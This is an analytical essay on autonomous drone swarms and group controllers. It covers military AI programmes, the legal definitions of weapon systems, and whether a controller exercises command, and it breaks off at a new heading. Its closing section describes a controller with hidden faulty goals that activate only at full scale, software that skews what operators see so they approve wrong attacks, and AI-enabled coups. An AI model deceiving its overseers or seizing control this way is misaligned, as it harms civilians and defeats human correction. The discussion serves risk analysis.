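EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes an AI "commander" to which Chinese researchers gave supreme command in large computer wargames at a university in Shijiazhuang. The researchers, who published their work in May 2024, had too few human commanders for the simulations. They also cited the principle that "the Party commands the gun", which explains why the AI has this authority only in wargames.

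Other work brings language models closer to real command systems. Defense One (2025) describes "Aiwu LLM+", from a laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The system combines language models, data analysis and a virtual assistant to plan tasks within command information systems. This resembles the top layer of an orchestrator, but it plans tasks for a staff, which is very different from sending them to drones.

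Procurement notices are better evidence of what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One sought a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another sought a system for coordinating autonomous vehicles that had to support deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy through trial and error.

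They found that most of the Chinese targeting requests concerned the first three of the US military's six targeting steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, and tracking it. The remaining steps are choosing the weapon and timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. A group controller matches drones to targets in the first of these, so the notices focus more on finding ships and tanks than on letting software assign weapons to them.

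That difference could be misleading, because Probasco and colleagues largely left out requests for autonomous vehicles, which would be the most likely to include software for assigning drones. They also had no access to classified requests. Most contracts were small and lasted three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a system, but not whether a supplier delivered a working one.

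According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese experts worry about keeping communications working in an intense war, about collecting good military data, and about weak testing standards. Poor testing would be a particular problem for learned policies.

### Does party control slow delegation or encourage it?

From July 2026 the *PLA Daily* ran at least four articles in favour of giving frontline commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin argued that troops missed opportunities when they had to ask permission level by level. They proposed that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow afterwards. In November, two air force researchers praised Ukraine's Delta battlefield software. They explained that Ukrainian troops can strike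 without asking if the target is inside their assigned area and they received the authority beforehand.

These ideas concern human officers, but the Ukrainian rule is very close to the pre-set limits described earlier, and a group controller could follow it. Automatically widening authority would be much riskier in software. A program would have to recognise the sudden threat, and an enemy could trigger the change with decoys. The group would then gain authority just when its information about the battle was least reliable.

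Sceptics of these proposals point to limits on delegated command. Shi and Zhao kept strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. Inside each unit, a party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. DroneXL reports that US analysts doubt the party will let officers decide for themselves. If they are right, the party seems unlikely to give a program that authority.

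Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, provides the most systematic evidence of the official line. In a keyword search of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles, Lim found that the number explicitly giving a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the newspaper made the point only slightly more often relative to its coverage of AI in command. Lim acknowledges that an official newspaper is evidence of what the institution is committed to saying, not of what officers believe.

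Analysts who expect more delegation base their view mainly on procurement, research and politics. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to guard against disloyalty. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for fighting in cities. The article sees a push to let AI make battlefield decisions with minimal human oversight.

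Recent purges give the political argument some force. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most experienced commanders, which left the seven-seat Central Military Commission with two members, one of them Xi. Lim thinks Xi may be betting that technology can make up for the loss, but doubts it will. Frightened officers may exaggerate their units' readiness, and those false reports would end up in the software's data. This problem is smaller for a drone group, because an inflated report doesn't change what a drone's camera records, though it could leave the controller relying on drones that don't fly.

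The two sides are partly talking about different subordinates, officers in one case and machines in the other. If headquarters sets the target values, harm weights and area for every drone group, and the officer at the front can only start or stop the group, the software makes more decisions than before and the officer makes fewer. Headquarters, however, has more control over how the force fights. Distrust of officers could therefore slow delegation to people and speed up delegation to machines. Probasco and colleagues note that decision-support systems can be used to centralize command, which fits this possibility.

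This would only partly satisfy the party. A program won't plot against Xi, but it can still do something nobody at headquarters expected, and jamming can keep headquarters from correcting it. None of the demonstrations showed who had set the group's limits or whether an officer could change them, so the case for this kind of centralized delegation rests more on incentives than on observed practice.

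### "Always under human control"

Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace human decision-making on the battlefield (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Liu also reports a *PLA Daily* warning that AI systems may alter facts to suit their users' biases and ignore alternatives to a choice already made. If they do, a commander with final authority would be approving their own biases.

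At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He did so again in Shenzhen in November, where President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. According to China's account of the talks, which Catherine Thorbecke cites in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

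The American account was more specific about war. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

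Both wordings would allow very different degrees of human control over a drone swarm. An operator who approves every target is involved in the decision, but so is one who marks an area, launches 96 drones and waits. China's position at the UN is similarly permissive, since it has defined the autonomous weapons it would ban so narrowly that the definition excludes a weapon humans can switch off.

Xi and President Biden made a clearer commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers a single decision and specifies who must make it. An equivalent commitment for drone groups would have to specify whether a human must choose each target and what the drones may do once they lose contact.

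## One weapon system or many: policy and law

Most rules on autonomous weapons apply to a "weapon system", but it is unclear whether the eight drones at the bridge are one weapon system or eight. Suppose a camera drone's software identifies an army truck, the group controller picks that truck as the target, and an armed drone flies into it, all without human approval. If the group is one system, it has selected and attacked a target by itself and is clearly an autonomous weapon. If each drone is a separate system, arguably none of them is an autonomous weapon, because the camera drone attacked nothing and the armed drone only flew into a target that the group controller had picked.

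### What separate reviews can miss

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine before adopting a new weapon whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Reviewers who examine one drone at a time can approve all eight without examining the group. In the earlier bus example, the group went wrong about 8% of the time, but reviewers examining the drones separately would have recorded 1% for each.

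Article 36 also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which narrows the gap. Releasing drones under a shared controller is arguably a new method, even if the state has already approved every drone. But each state decides for itself whether it has adopted a new method, and one that wants to avoid another review could describe the controller as a minor upgrade.

Whether a group of drones counts as one weapon system or many also changes how many attacks a limit allows. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), recommended limiting the number of attacks a system can carry out autonomously. Under a limit of one, the bridge group may attack once if it counts as a single system, but four times if each armed drone counts as a separate system.

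### Where a weapon system ends

NATO's definition of a weapon system, which Lundgren and Wood quote, includes one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery "required for self-sufficiency". US doctrine uses nearly the same words. This definition could easily cover the controller, all eight drones and the operator.

"Required" is an awkward test for a swarm, though. If two camera drones can each take over the other's job when one is shot down, the group doesn't strictly require either of them. The better a group is at replacing its losses, the fewer of its drones are individually necessary, so a strict reading would leave drones that plainly take part in the attack out of the weapon system.

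The definitions of autonomy add a different test:

| Source | What belongs to the system | What makes it autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | One or more weapons, with the equipment and people needed for self-sufficiency | Not covered |
| US Directive 3000.09 | A "weapon system" | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |
| Red Cross | A weapon system | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention |
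| UN draft, December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | It can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator |
| UN report, September 2026 | Weapons and technological components "operating together" | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it |

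The American definition has the most immediate consequences, because it determines which weapons need the Pentagon's senior review. Under Directive 3000.09, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct that review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes them as weapons that engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected.

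The directive may soon change, since the Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating it passed in September. Lundgren and Wood still used the 2023 text as the department's definition in a draft dated 3 November, so that text is the best guide to American policy for now.

### The UN report of September 2026

The UN group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report sets out elements of a possible future agreement and creates no legal obligations. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report recommended that states endorse the elements at a conference that November and decide how to continue the work.

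Paragraph 25 contains the new definition. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the older requirement of functional integration included a component only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would be excluded, since the battery can fire without it. The group's chair maintained that "operating together" means the same thing. The article questions this, because sensors, software and weapons can operate together in a much looser combination that changes with the circumstances.

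The looser wording suits swarms better. It covers both camera drones at the bridge, even though either could replace the other. But it may also cover the weather station, and perhaps any sensor that could contribute to an attack. EJIL: Talk! warns that states might then have to review equipment that isn't a weapon. For drone groups, a definition that covers too much still seems better than one that leaves out half the group.

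According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put two further understandings on record before the report's adoption. First, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. Second, an exception for a "specific group of targets" applies only if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. The exception doesn't apply if they specify only a type of target and the system picks the objects.

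At the bridge, an operator might pick out a column of four trucks and let the controller decide which drone attacks which truck, in what order, and which drone to risk. The exception would cover that attack but not the original order to stop "military vehicles", because then the software would choose the trucks. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons is much the same. Both definitions therefore depend heavily on who picks the targets and hardly at all on who decides what happens to the drones. A good deal of mission-level autonomy falls outside them even if the whole group counts as one system.

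The exception is also hard to reconcile with the test of capability. A controller that can choose its own targets keeps that capability even when an operator picks out a column for it. During the negotiations, one delegation argued that the essential question was who determines the target, according to another United Nations transcript. That test would be easier to apply to a particular attack, but much less useful for reviewing a weapon before it is used.

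Paragraph 36 deals with human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the main contents of the draft during the final week of talks:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the system complies with the law
- limits on scale, types of target, time, space and number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the system

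The effect of the third item may depend on whether a group of drones counts as one system or many. If eight drones are one system, the controller can move drone five from one truck to another without changing the system's parameters. If drone five is a separate system, it has received a new target, and a human should arguably have approved the change. Counting the drones separately makes the initial review weaker, but it could make this rule much stricter.

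Türkiye stated for the record that paragraph 36(d) doesn't preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. On that reading, a controller could reassign drones freely under an approved plan. Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, said it would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

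The adopted report refers to both control and human judgment, but states still disagreed about how much control to require. A week after its adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia said states should decide on the forms of control themselves. Austria said humans must always remain in control, and complained that important paragraphs had disappeared after last-minute demands from a few delegations.

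ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore a restriction that had already been dropped before the final week, which allowed these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. Group control could make that kind of mistaken strike more likely if one drone finds the bus and an armed drone takes ten minutes to arrive.

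The United States reported an understanding on human involvement after its November talks with China. The understanding doesn't help settle whether a group of drones is one weapon system or many, because it has no agreed text to show whether one human decision could cover the whole group.

### Five hard cases

In the first case, described at the start of this section, one drone selects the target and another fires. Under the UN's new wording, the two drones and the controller are one system because they operate together. Under the December wording, the answer could depend on whether the armed drone had a camera good enough to find the truck without help. Under the American directive, it depends on how broadly reviewers read "weapon system". They couldn't avoid the issue by calling the controller the armed drone's operator because, as Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator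 as a person.

Drones may also join mid-mission. EJIL: Talk! notes that under the UN definition, it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of components will form the weapon. Reviewers can still approve a range of combinations. A group of up to eight drones of the four types at the bridge has 494 possible mixes. That is far too many to test in flight but few enough to simulate, so a review could cover all of them and exclude a ninth drone or a fifth type. The simulations would also have to include drones arriving and leaving during a mission, since a mix that works from the start might fail when it changes partway through.

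Suppose next that a British group and a Turkish group meet over the same road and begin to share targets. Because they now operate together, they count as one system under the UN wording, and neither country has reviewed that system. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, but Türkiye isn't. The two groups may also follow different rules, with British operators approving every attack and Turkish operators approving only a plan. A British camera drone could then find a target, and a Turkish drone could attack that target without the approval Britain requires. It would be sensible for allies to review the combination before a joint operation, and to have the software block target sharing with any group the review didn't cover.

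A software update that changes the allocation weights is harder to notice. In the earlier example with two targets, lowering one target's value from 4.1 to 3.9 sent the second drone elsewhere. The drones, warheads and image software stayed the same, so reviewers who treated each drone as a separate system might find nothing new to examine. According to the Congressional Research Service, a change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require retesting under the US directive. The UN group's December draft recommended reviewing any modification that significantly affects how a system selects targets or its expected effects. That is the better trigger because a tiny change to a number can affect targeting more than a complete rewrite of the map display.

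Commanders need to adjust target values during a war, and a legal review of every adjustment would be unworkable. Reviewers could instead approve a range for each value after testing how the group behaves across it. Commanders could then change a value within its range by ordinary order, and would need a new review only to go beyond it.

Finally, the controller may be on a crewed aircraft, as when software in a fighter directs two collaborative combat aircraft. The group is no less autonomous for having a pilot nearby if the pilot has only told it to guard an area. Moving the program from the fighter to one of the uncrewed jets wouldn't change what it decides, so it shouldn't change the legal answer. NATO's definition of a weapon system causes some confusion because it includes personnel. If the pilot is part of the system, then when the pilot picks a target, the system has in a sense picked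 it. Lundgren and Wood avoid this by limiting autonomous weapons to "machine-based" systems.

### One attack or several

One weapon system can carry out dozens of attacks, so the number of systems doesn't determine the number of attacks. Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, take precautions to protect civilians, and refrain from an attack if they expect excessive harm. Anyone able to call off an attack must do so if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. The UN group's December draft confirmed that these obligations fall on states and people, not machines.

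If the whole bridge mission is a single attack, the operator who approves the plan has to verify as much as possible before launch. If each strike is a separate attack, someone must verify each truck. The second reading seems right for targets the drones find later, because an operator can't have verified a truck that hadn't yet appeared. That reading is less convincing when the operator has picked out all four trucks in one column. In practice, the two readings differ most when the radio link is down, since nobody can verify a new target.

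Whether an attack is proportionate can depend on whether the drones' strikes are judged separately or together. The law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It sets no numerical ratio, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a commander would accept at most one expected civilian death to block the bridge. Destroying any one of four trucks would block it, with 0.4 expected civilian deaths. Each strike is acceptable when judged alone. If the controller sends four drones at once, one to each truck, the expected deaths rise to 1.6 for the same blocked bridge. The combined attack is then excessive unless destroying the other three trucks has substantial military value of its own.

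The limit on harm per strike discussed earlier wouldn't prevent this. Designers would also need to limit the group's total harm, and drones in a decentralized group would have to keep a shared count of that harm even when jamming interrupted their messages.

Judging the group as a whole can also permit a strike that would be unlawful on its own. Suppose one drone has to hit a guard post beside some houses so that another can reach an important radar. Destroying the radar might justify the danger to the houses even if destroying the guard post alone would not. Several states, including Britain, declared when they joined the protocol that they would assess the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. That seems reasonable for the drones as long as the commander also counts the harm from the whole attack. Otherwise, the commander could weigh the radar's full value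 against the harm from each strike separately, and approve a series of strikes whose combined harm outweighs that value.

### Unlawful, or weapons of mass destruction?

Pollard argues that many deployments of armed swarms would be unlawful. The law supports that conclusion at least where nobody can predict well enough what the group will do. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, and paragraph 32 of the UN draft applied the same rule to autonomous weapons. Changing membership, jamming and emergent behaviour all make a group harder to predict. Lundgren and Wood similarly argue that it would be illegal to field a single weapon that could rewrite its own program, because no review could establish that its use would be lawful.

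A supporter of swarms can reply that the law judges most weapons by how people use them. A group that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea could be lawful, although the same group over a market town might not be. A swarm with fixed software and a tested range of members is also much more predictable than a weapon that rewrites itself. Both points are fair, but neither contradicts a claim about many deployments. At the bridge, where the software had a 45% chance of mistaking at least one civilian vehicle for a military one, an unsupervised group would be hard to defend. With ten civilian vehicles and a limit of one attack, the arguments for and against would be much more evenly balanced.

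Kallenborn argues that some swarms are weapons of mass destruction because, like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, they could kill on a huge scale and their users couldn't reliably keep them from harming civilians. The argument covers only armed swarms that operate without human control. It depends on counting the group as one weapon, since nobody would call a single quadcopter with a grenade a weapon of mass destruction.

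In 1948 a UN commission included in its definition of weapons of mass destruction any future weapon comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb or to lethal chemical and biological weapons. If every drone that got through killed one person, a swarm would need 10,000 successful drones to kill 10,000 people, which is 50 times the size of the Chinese group of 200. It would need far fewer if the drones carried bigger warheads or attacked crowds or chemical plants.

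Critics can also point out that massed artillery kills thousands without being classed as a weapon of mass destruction, and that a drone, unlike a shell, may recognise a civilian and turn away. The comparison with artillery is weaker when the drones share a fault. If 1,000 drones have the same flaw in their image software, they may all make the same mistake at about the same time, whereas artillery crews don't usually all misread the map in the same way. Even so, it seems premature to call any drone group known to exist a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn's argument is more useful as a reason to make reviews stricter as groups get larger, which neither the American directive nor the UN definition does.

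### Definitions built from modules

Lundgren and Wood doubt that any single definition can serve every purpose. They consider the UN wording too broad, because a weapon meant only to hit equipment may still be "capable of" causing deaths, for instance when debris from its target falls on a town. They also show how a narrow definition can serve a political aim. Britain's defence ministry once defined autonomous systems as capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Companies now sell orchestrators meant to do roughly what that definition describes.

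Their alternative starts with a base definition: machine-based weapon systems that, if properly functioning and once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add modules for the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the targets are people or equipment, and other features, such as "swarmed". A reviewer could describe the bridge group as a swarmed, anti-materiel system that finds and assigns targets autonomously but waits for a human before attacking. That description is much more informative than "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous".

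The phrase "if properly functioning" also means that a group temporarily cut in half by jamming would still be the system that reviewers approved, so its owner couldn't claim that the rules had stopped applying.

One objection is that states would choose whichever modules exempted their own weapons. Lundgren and Wood want the people affected to write definitions together and be open about their political aims, which is good advice for a working group but may be too much to expect of rival armies. The proposal also doesn't settle how to count weapon systems, because "swarmed" doesn't specify where one swarm ends and another begins. The module would need to specify the maximum number of drones, the types that may join, the range of each allocation weight and any other groups the swarm may share targets with. Reviewers could then test a swarm within those limits as a single system, and a group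 that went outside them would need a new review before it could lawfully be sent on another mission.

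## Is directing a group of drones a form of command?

Even if lawyers treat a swarm as one weapon system, its controller may be doing more than aiming a weapon. The case for calling its work command goes like this:

1. To command is, in substance, to divide scarce forces among competing ends, accept losses and bind subordinates.
2. Group controllers do all of this.
3. So group controllers exercise command in substance, whatever their legal status.

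At the bridge, a controller might put three armed drones at the north end and one at the south, and send a camera drone low enough to be shot at. If a lieutenant did the same with eight soldiers, people would readily call it command.

The argument depends heavily on the words "in substance". *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian Defence Force's explanation of its five elements of command. A commander *has* responsibility, authority and accountability, and *does* two things: make decisions and lead. The argument leaves out the three things a commander has. It also leaves out leading, since drones don't need encouragement under fire, so it is only a claim about who makes the decisions.

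"Bind" is also too strong a word, because a drone just runs the task it receives and, unlike a soldier bound by an order, could not disobey. The weaker claim that the controller's output determines what the drones do is enough for the argument.

### Is command a legal office?

The obvious objection is that command belongs to a lawfully appointed person, and a program has no rank and no court can punish it. The Australian definition given earlier requires such a person, and the definition in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* requires a "properly designated commander".

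This refutes any claim that software *holds* command. But even among humans, the holder of a command does not always do the work of commanding. In the First World War, Erich Ludendorff was formally Paul von Hindenburg's deputy, yet he made many of the decisions issued in Hindenburg's name.

Software could produce a similar split without anyone intending it. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson expects that no commander will give up the right to issue orders. The problem is advice that a commander can't check. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen about once in 10,000 times. The move baffled expert commentators, and later analysis suggested that it won the game. A commander who receives a recommendation like that can reject it and lose the advantage that the software was meant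 to provide, or follow it and issue an order based on reasoning that they neither produced nor understand. Simpson concludes that responsibility may then have to be divided among several people, even though a human approved the order.

Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane, competent soldier whose role in a decision system has shrunk so far that they know too little, or can do too little, to be responsible, though they may still be blamed.

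A drone's log might contain a valid instruction from the group controller without showing which officer authorised the attack. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They explain that current protocols for software agents can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is accountable for it.

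A narrower version of the argument therefore holds. Group controllers may make the kinds of decisions commanders make, while a human remains the commander and keeps the responsibility.

### Does the controller only optimise what a human fixed?

A human chose the goal, the limits and the allocation weights, so one could say that the controller only calculates what follows from them. That is a fair description of the earlier example with two drones and two targets, because a commander could do the same algebra by hand.

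But human subordinates also work towards goals that someone else chose, and we still say that they make decisions. A fixed goal can also lead to choices that nobody foresaw. AlphaGo's designers had it maximise the chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. That is harmless in Go, but suppose one plan has a 90% chance of closing the bridge and loses seven drones, while another has an 89% chance and loses one. A controller built the same way would choose the first plan, giving up six more drones for one percentage point.

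Designers can add a penalty for losses, but only if they anticipate the need for one. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's "reasoning" may be so alien that humans can neither follow it at the time nor reconstruct it afterwards.

The objection is harder to sustain when a machine sets aside part of its order. Hepworth and colleagues imagine an uncrewed ground vehicle taking a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander approves a route and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the purpose of the order was to save a life. The commander approves the detour partway through. Hepworth and colleagues think a good human subordinate would have done the same.

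If engineers programmed the vehicle to put survival above the travel limit, a human set that priority too, but no human did if the software inferred it from a spoken order. The story is also an easy case, because the overrun is small, the soldier reaches the hospital, and the late approval does no harm. If an armed group of drones had exceeded its limits and attacked trucks at the ford, a commander who disapproved afterwards couldn't have undone the attack. That seems a good reason to let an ambulance exceed its orders but forbid an armed group to do so.

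The strength of the objection depends on whether the human could have predicted the decision from the settings, which armies could measure. Before a mission, the commander could look at 50 simulated situations and predict which drones the controller will send and which it will risk. A commander who gets 48 right can reasonably say that the controller carries out their decisions, but one who gets only 20 right has handed many of those decisions over to it, even if the weights are on file.

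### Dispatchers, missiles and ship defence

An ambulance dispatcher tells crews where to go. A dispatcher with one ambulance and two heart attack patients must also choose which patient to send it to, and may have to accept that someone dies. Nobody thinks this makes the dispatcher a military commander, and it wouldn't make software one either if software did the job.

One reply is that a commander may deliberately sacrifice part of a force to achieve something with the rest, whereas a dispatcher expects the ambulances to come back and would be very bad at the job if they kept getting lost.

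Cooperating missiles are a better counterexample, because they do get used up. In the American test, four bombs coordinated to divide up the targets, so their software allocated weapons as a group controller does. But whoever released the bombs had already accepted the loss of all four. The software couldn't save one for later or send it back.

Automated ship defence is a harder example to dismiss. The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Larger systems, such as the US Navy's Aegis, can also assign interceptor missiles to several threats at once. A ship carries a limited number of interceptors, so firing two at the first threat leaves fewer for the next, and the crew's lives depend on the choice. Navies have used such systems for decades, but few people would say that Aegis commands anything.

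These systems have a narrow scope. They protect a ship for a few minutes against objects flying at it, and the crew aboard can switch them off. But Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, suspect that the humans who supervise the Phalanx, or the similar gun that protects land bases from rockets, are unlikely to contradict it, so the machine is in effect in charge. They may well be right, but the machine is then deciding when to fire a gun, which is a more limited role than directing a force.

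These counterexamples show that the definition of command at the start of the argument is too broad, because a controller can allocate resources, even weapons, without exercising command. It also matters whether the controller could have held back what it uses up, how long it keeps making the decisions, and whether anyone can correct it.

### Seven tests

Seven questions separate these cases better than a single definition:

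- **Targets:** does it choose particular objects to attack?
- **Losses:** does it decide which of its own units to lose or use up, when it could have kept them?
- **Reserve:** does it hold units back for something that hasn't happened yet?
- **Departure:** can it set aside an earlier instruction because the situation has changed?
- **Contact:** does it go on deciding when nobody can reach it?
- **Supervision:** do its choices affect what its superiors see, or whether they can intervene?
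- **People:** does it tell humans what to do?

The columns for the CCA flight and the naval group describe armed forces' plans, because the published tests don't yet show such groups operating.

| Test | Automated ship defence | Cooperating missiles | Three drones in Ukraine | CCA flight | Naval group | Human squad leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Yes | Yes, within set limits | Accounts differ | No, under the official rule | If its orders allow | Yes |
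| Losses | Ammunition only | No, humans commit them all at launch | Mostly bombs | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve | Ammunition only | No | No sign of it | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Departure | No | No | Swaps jobs | Within set parameters | Probably has to | Yes |
| Contact | No | Yes, for minutes | Possibly, for a short time | Yes, but perhaps not to attack | Yes, for days | Yes |
| Supervision | Barely | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
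| People | No | No | No | No | Not as planned | Yes |

The entry on targets for Ukraine is uncertain because summaries of the same Wall Street Journal story differ. In the version given earlier, the operator orders the attack after the drones find something. According to Mezha's *In Ukraine, swarms of drones are being used against the occupiers*, Swarmer's founder said that the operator begins by setting the search area and telling the group to attack on detection. If that is right, the drones pick the target. The difference could be a translation error, but whether a human saw the trench before the bombs fell depends on which version is correct. On the other tests, this group does little that resembles command.

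The naval group probably has to depart from its orders at times, because orders for a long patrol will eventually conflict, as when fog comes down during radio silence. It can also cause trouble without firing anything. Devitt gives the example of uncrewed submarines that damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters.

Some of these answers matter more than others, so it would be a mistake to add them up into a score. Holding a reserve is especially strong evidence of command, because a controller that keeps a drone back while a truck crosses the bridge has weighed a visible target against one that may never come, using either its own estimate of the future or someone else's. Contact and supervision matter because they determine whether a human can correct the controller's decisions.

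The squad leader's column also leaves something out. A squad leader can refuse an unlawful order, and has to answer for obeying one.

### Should the line be lower or higher?

Some people would draw the line lower, at any selection of targets. They consider choosing who dies the gravest decision in war, and placing relays minor by comparison. On this view, even a single homing missile already has too much authority, and groups of drones add nothing new in principle.

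That is a serious position on which weapons to allow, but a grave decision isn't necessarily a command decision. A sniper chooses whom to shoot but may command nobody, and a general may spend a whole war without choosing an individual target. Of the machines in the table, the ship-defence system most clearly selects targets, but it does almost nothing else listed there. The naval group could be unarmed and still decide which vessels to risk, what to hold back and when to stop transmitting. If the line were drawn at target selection, the ship-defence gun would count as exercising command and an unarmed naval group would not.

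Others would draw the line higher, where machines set missions or direct people. Sparrow and Henschke expect this to happen because software is better at planning than robots are at moving through mud or loading shells. The efficient team therefore has a machine making the plans and humans carrying them out, like the minotaur in their title, with its human body and animal head. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms direct workers to the items they need to fetch. In war, a headset might begin by advising soldiers which building is dangerous. If the advice is usually right and draws on sensor data the soldiers can't see, ignoring it puts the whole squad at risk, so it has the force of an order even though nobody decided that it should.

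Soldiers may resist being directed by machines. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to serve in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans. But this reluctance, reported in a survey, may not last long if the teams directed by machines win.

The higher line has some basis, since only people can be commanded in the full sense of receiving an order, understanding it and deciding to obey. But it would exclude directing a force of a hundred drones that fought for a village while its soldiers stayed in a bunker. A group controller can also cross the line without anyone recognizing that it has given an order to risk a life. Its schedule for battery changes may require drone four to be on its launch pad at 04:40, and a soldier then has to walk across open ground to get it ready.

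A better place for the line seems to be in between, where a controller can sacrifice units it could have kept and nobody above it can correct the decision in time. The three drones in Ukraine probably fall below that line, and a week-long naval patrol would be above it. A CCA flight could cross it mid-mission, when the pilot gives a vaguer order or the link fails. Wood and colleagues expect pressure to cross it even when the link works, because a faster fight makes the human look like a bottleneck.

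### What a controller with wrong aims could do

A controller can have the wrong goal because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, training produced a goal they didn't intend, or an intruder changed the goal. A single weapon can have the same problem, but the consequences are different.

Suppose an army has 100 armed drones that each fly alone, with a 1% chance per flight of attacking the wrong target. If the army grounds the fleet after the first wrong attack, it can expect about 100 flights before that happens, and the fault harms one target. Now suppose one controller directs all 100 drones and has a faulty goal that affects its behaviour only when all of them are in the air. Every smaller flight goes well and makes the army more confident, so the first sign of trouble could be 100 wrong attacks at once.

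An intruder could cause this deliberately by waiting for the right day. It could also happen by accident, if a learned policy behaved well in every situation its testers tried and first met an untested one during a large operation. In either case, the harm is greater because the drones act together, and the timing means there is no warning.

Unlike a faulty missile, a controller can also shape what humans see. As the bridge example showed, human approval is a weaker safeguard when the same software positions the cameras and the relay. If that software has the wrong aims, it could show every convoy only from an angle that makes it look military, and the operator might approve each attack in good faith.

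*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an argument about hijacking by the research group Forethought. Once fully autonomous military systems are widespread, someone with advanced hacking abilities could compromise many at the same time, disabling some and seizing others, and so turn a constitutional crisis into the collapse of democratic institutions. The hijacker wouldn't need most of the army, because past coups have succeeded with very few forces and excellent timing. An AI system pursuing its own aims could in principle do the same without a human plotter.

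Drones can't disobey, so "binding subordinates" is a poor description of what a group controller does. Their inability to disobey also makes the controller attractive to someone plotting a coup. Plotters have to persuade soldiers, who can refuse, delay or tell someone, but they don't have to persuade the drones under a group controller. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops and special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament.

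The scenario assumes a great deal, including that the systems are widespread, armed, near the capital and vulnerable to the same attack. No drone group known to have fought so far comes close to meeting these conditions. The scenario is better read as a reason not to build such a force than as a forecast.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

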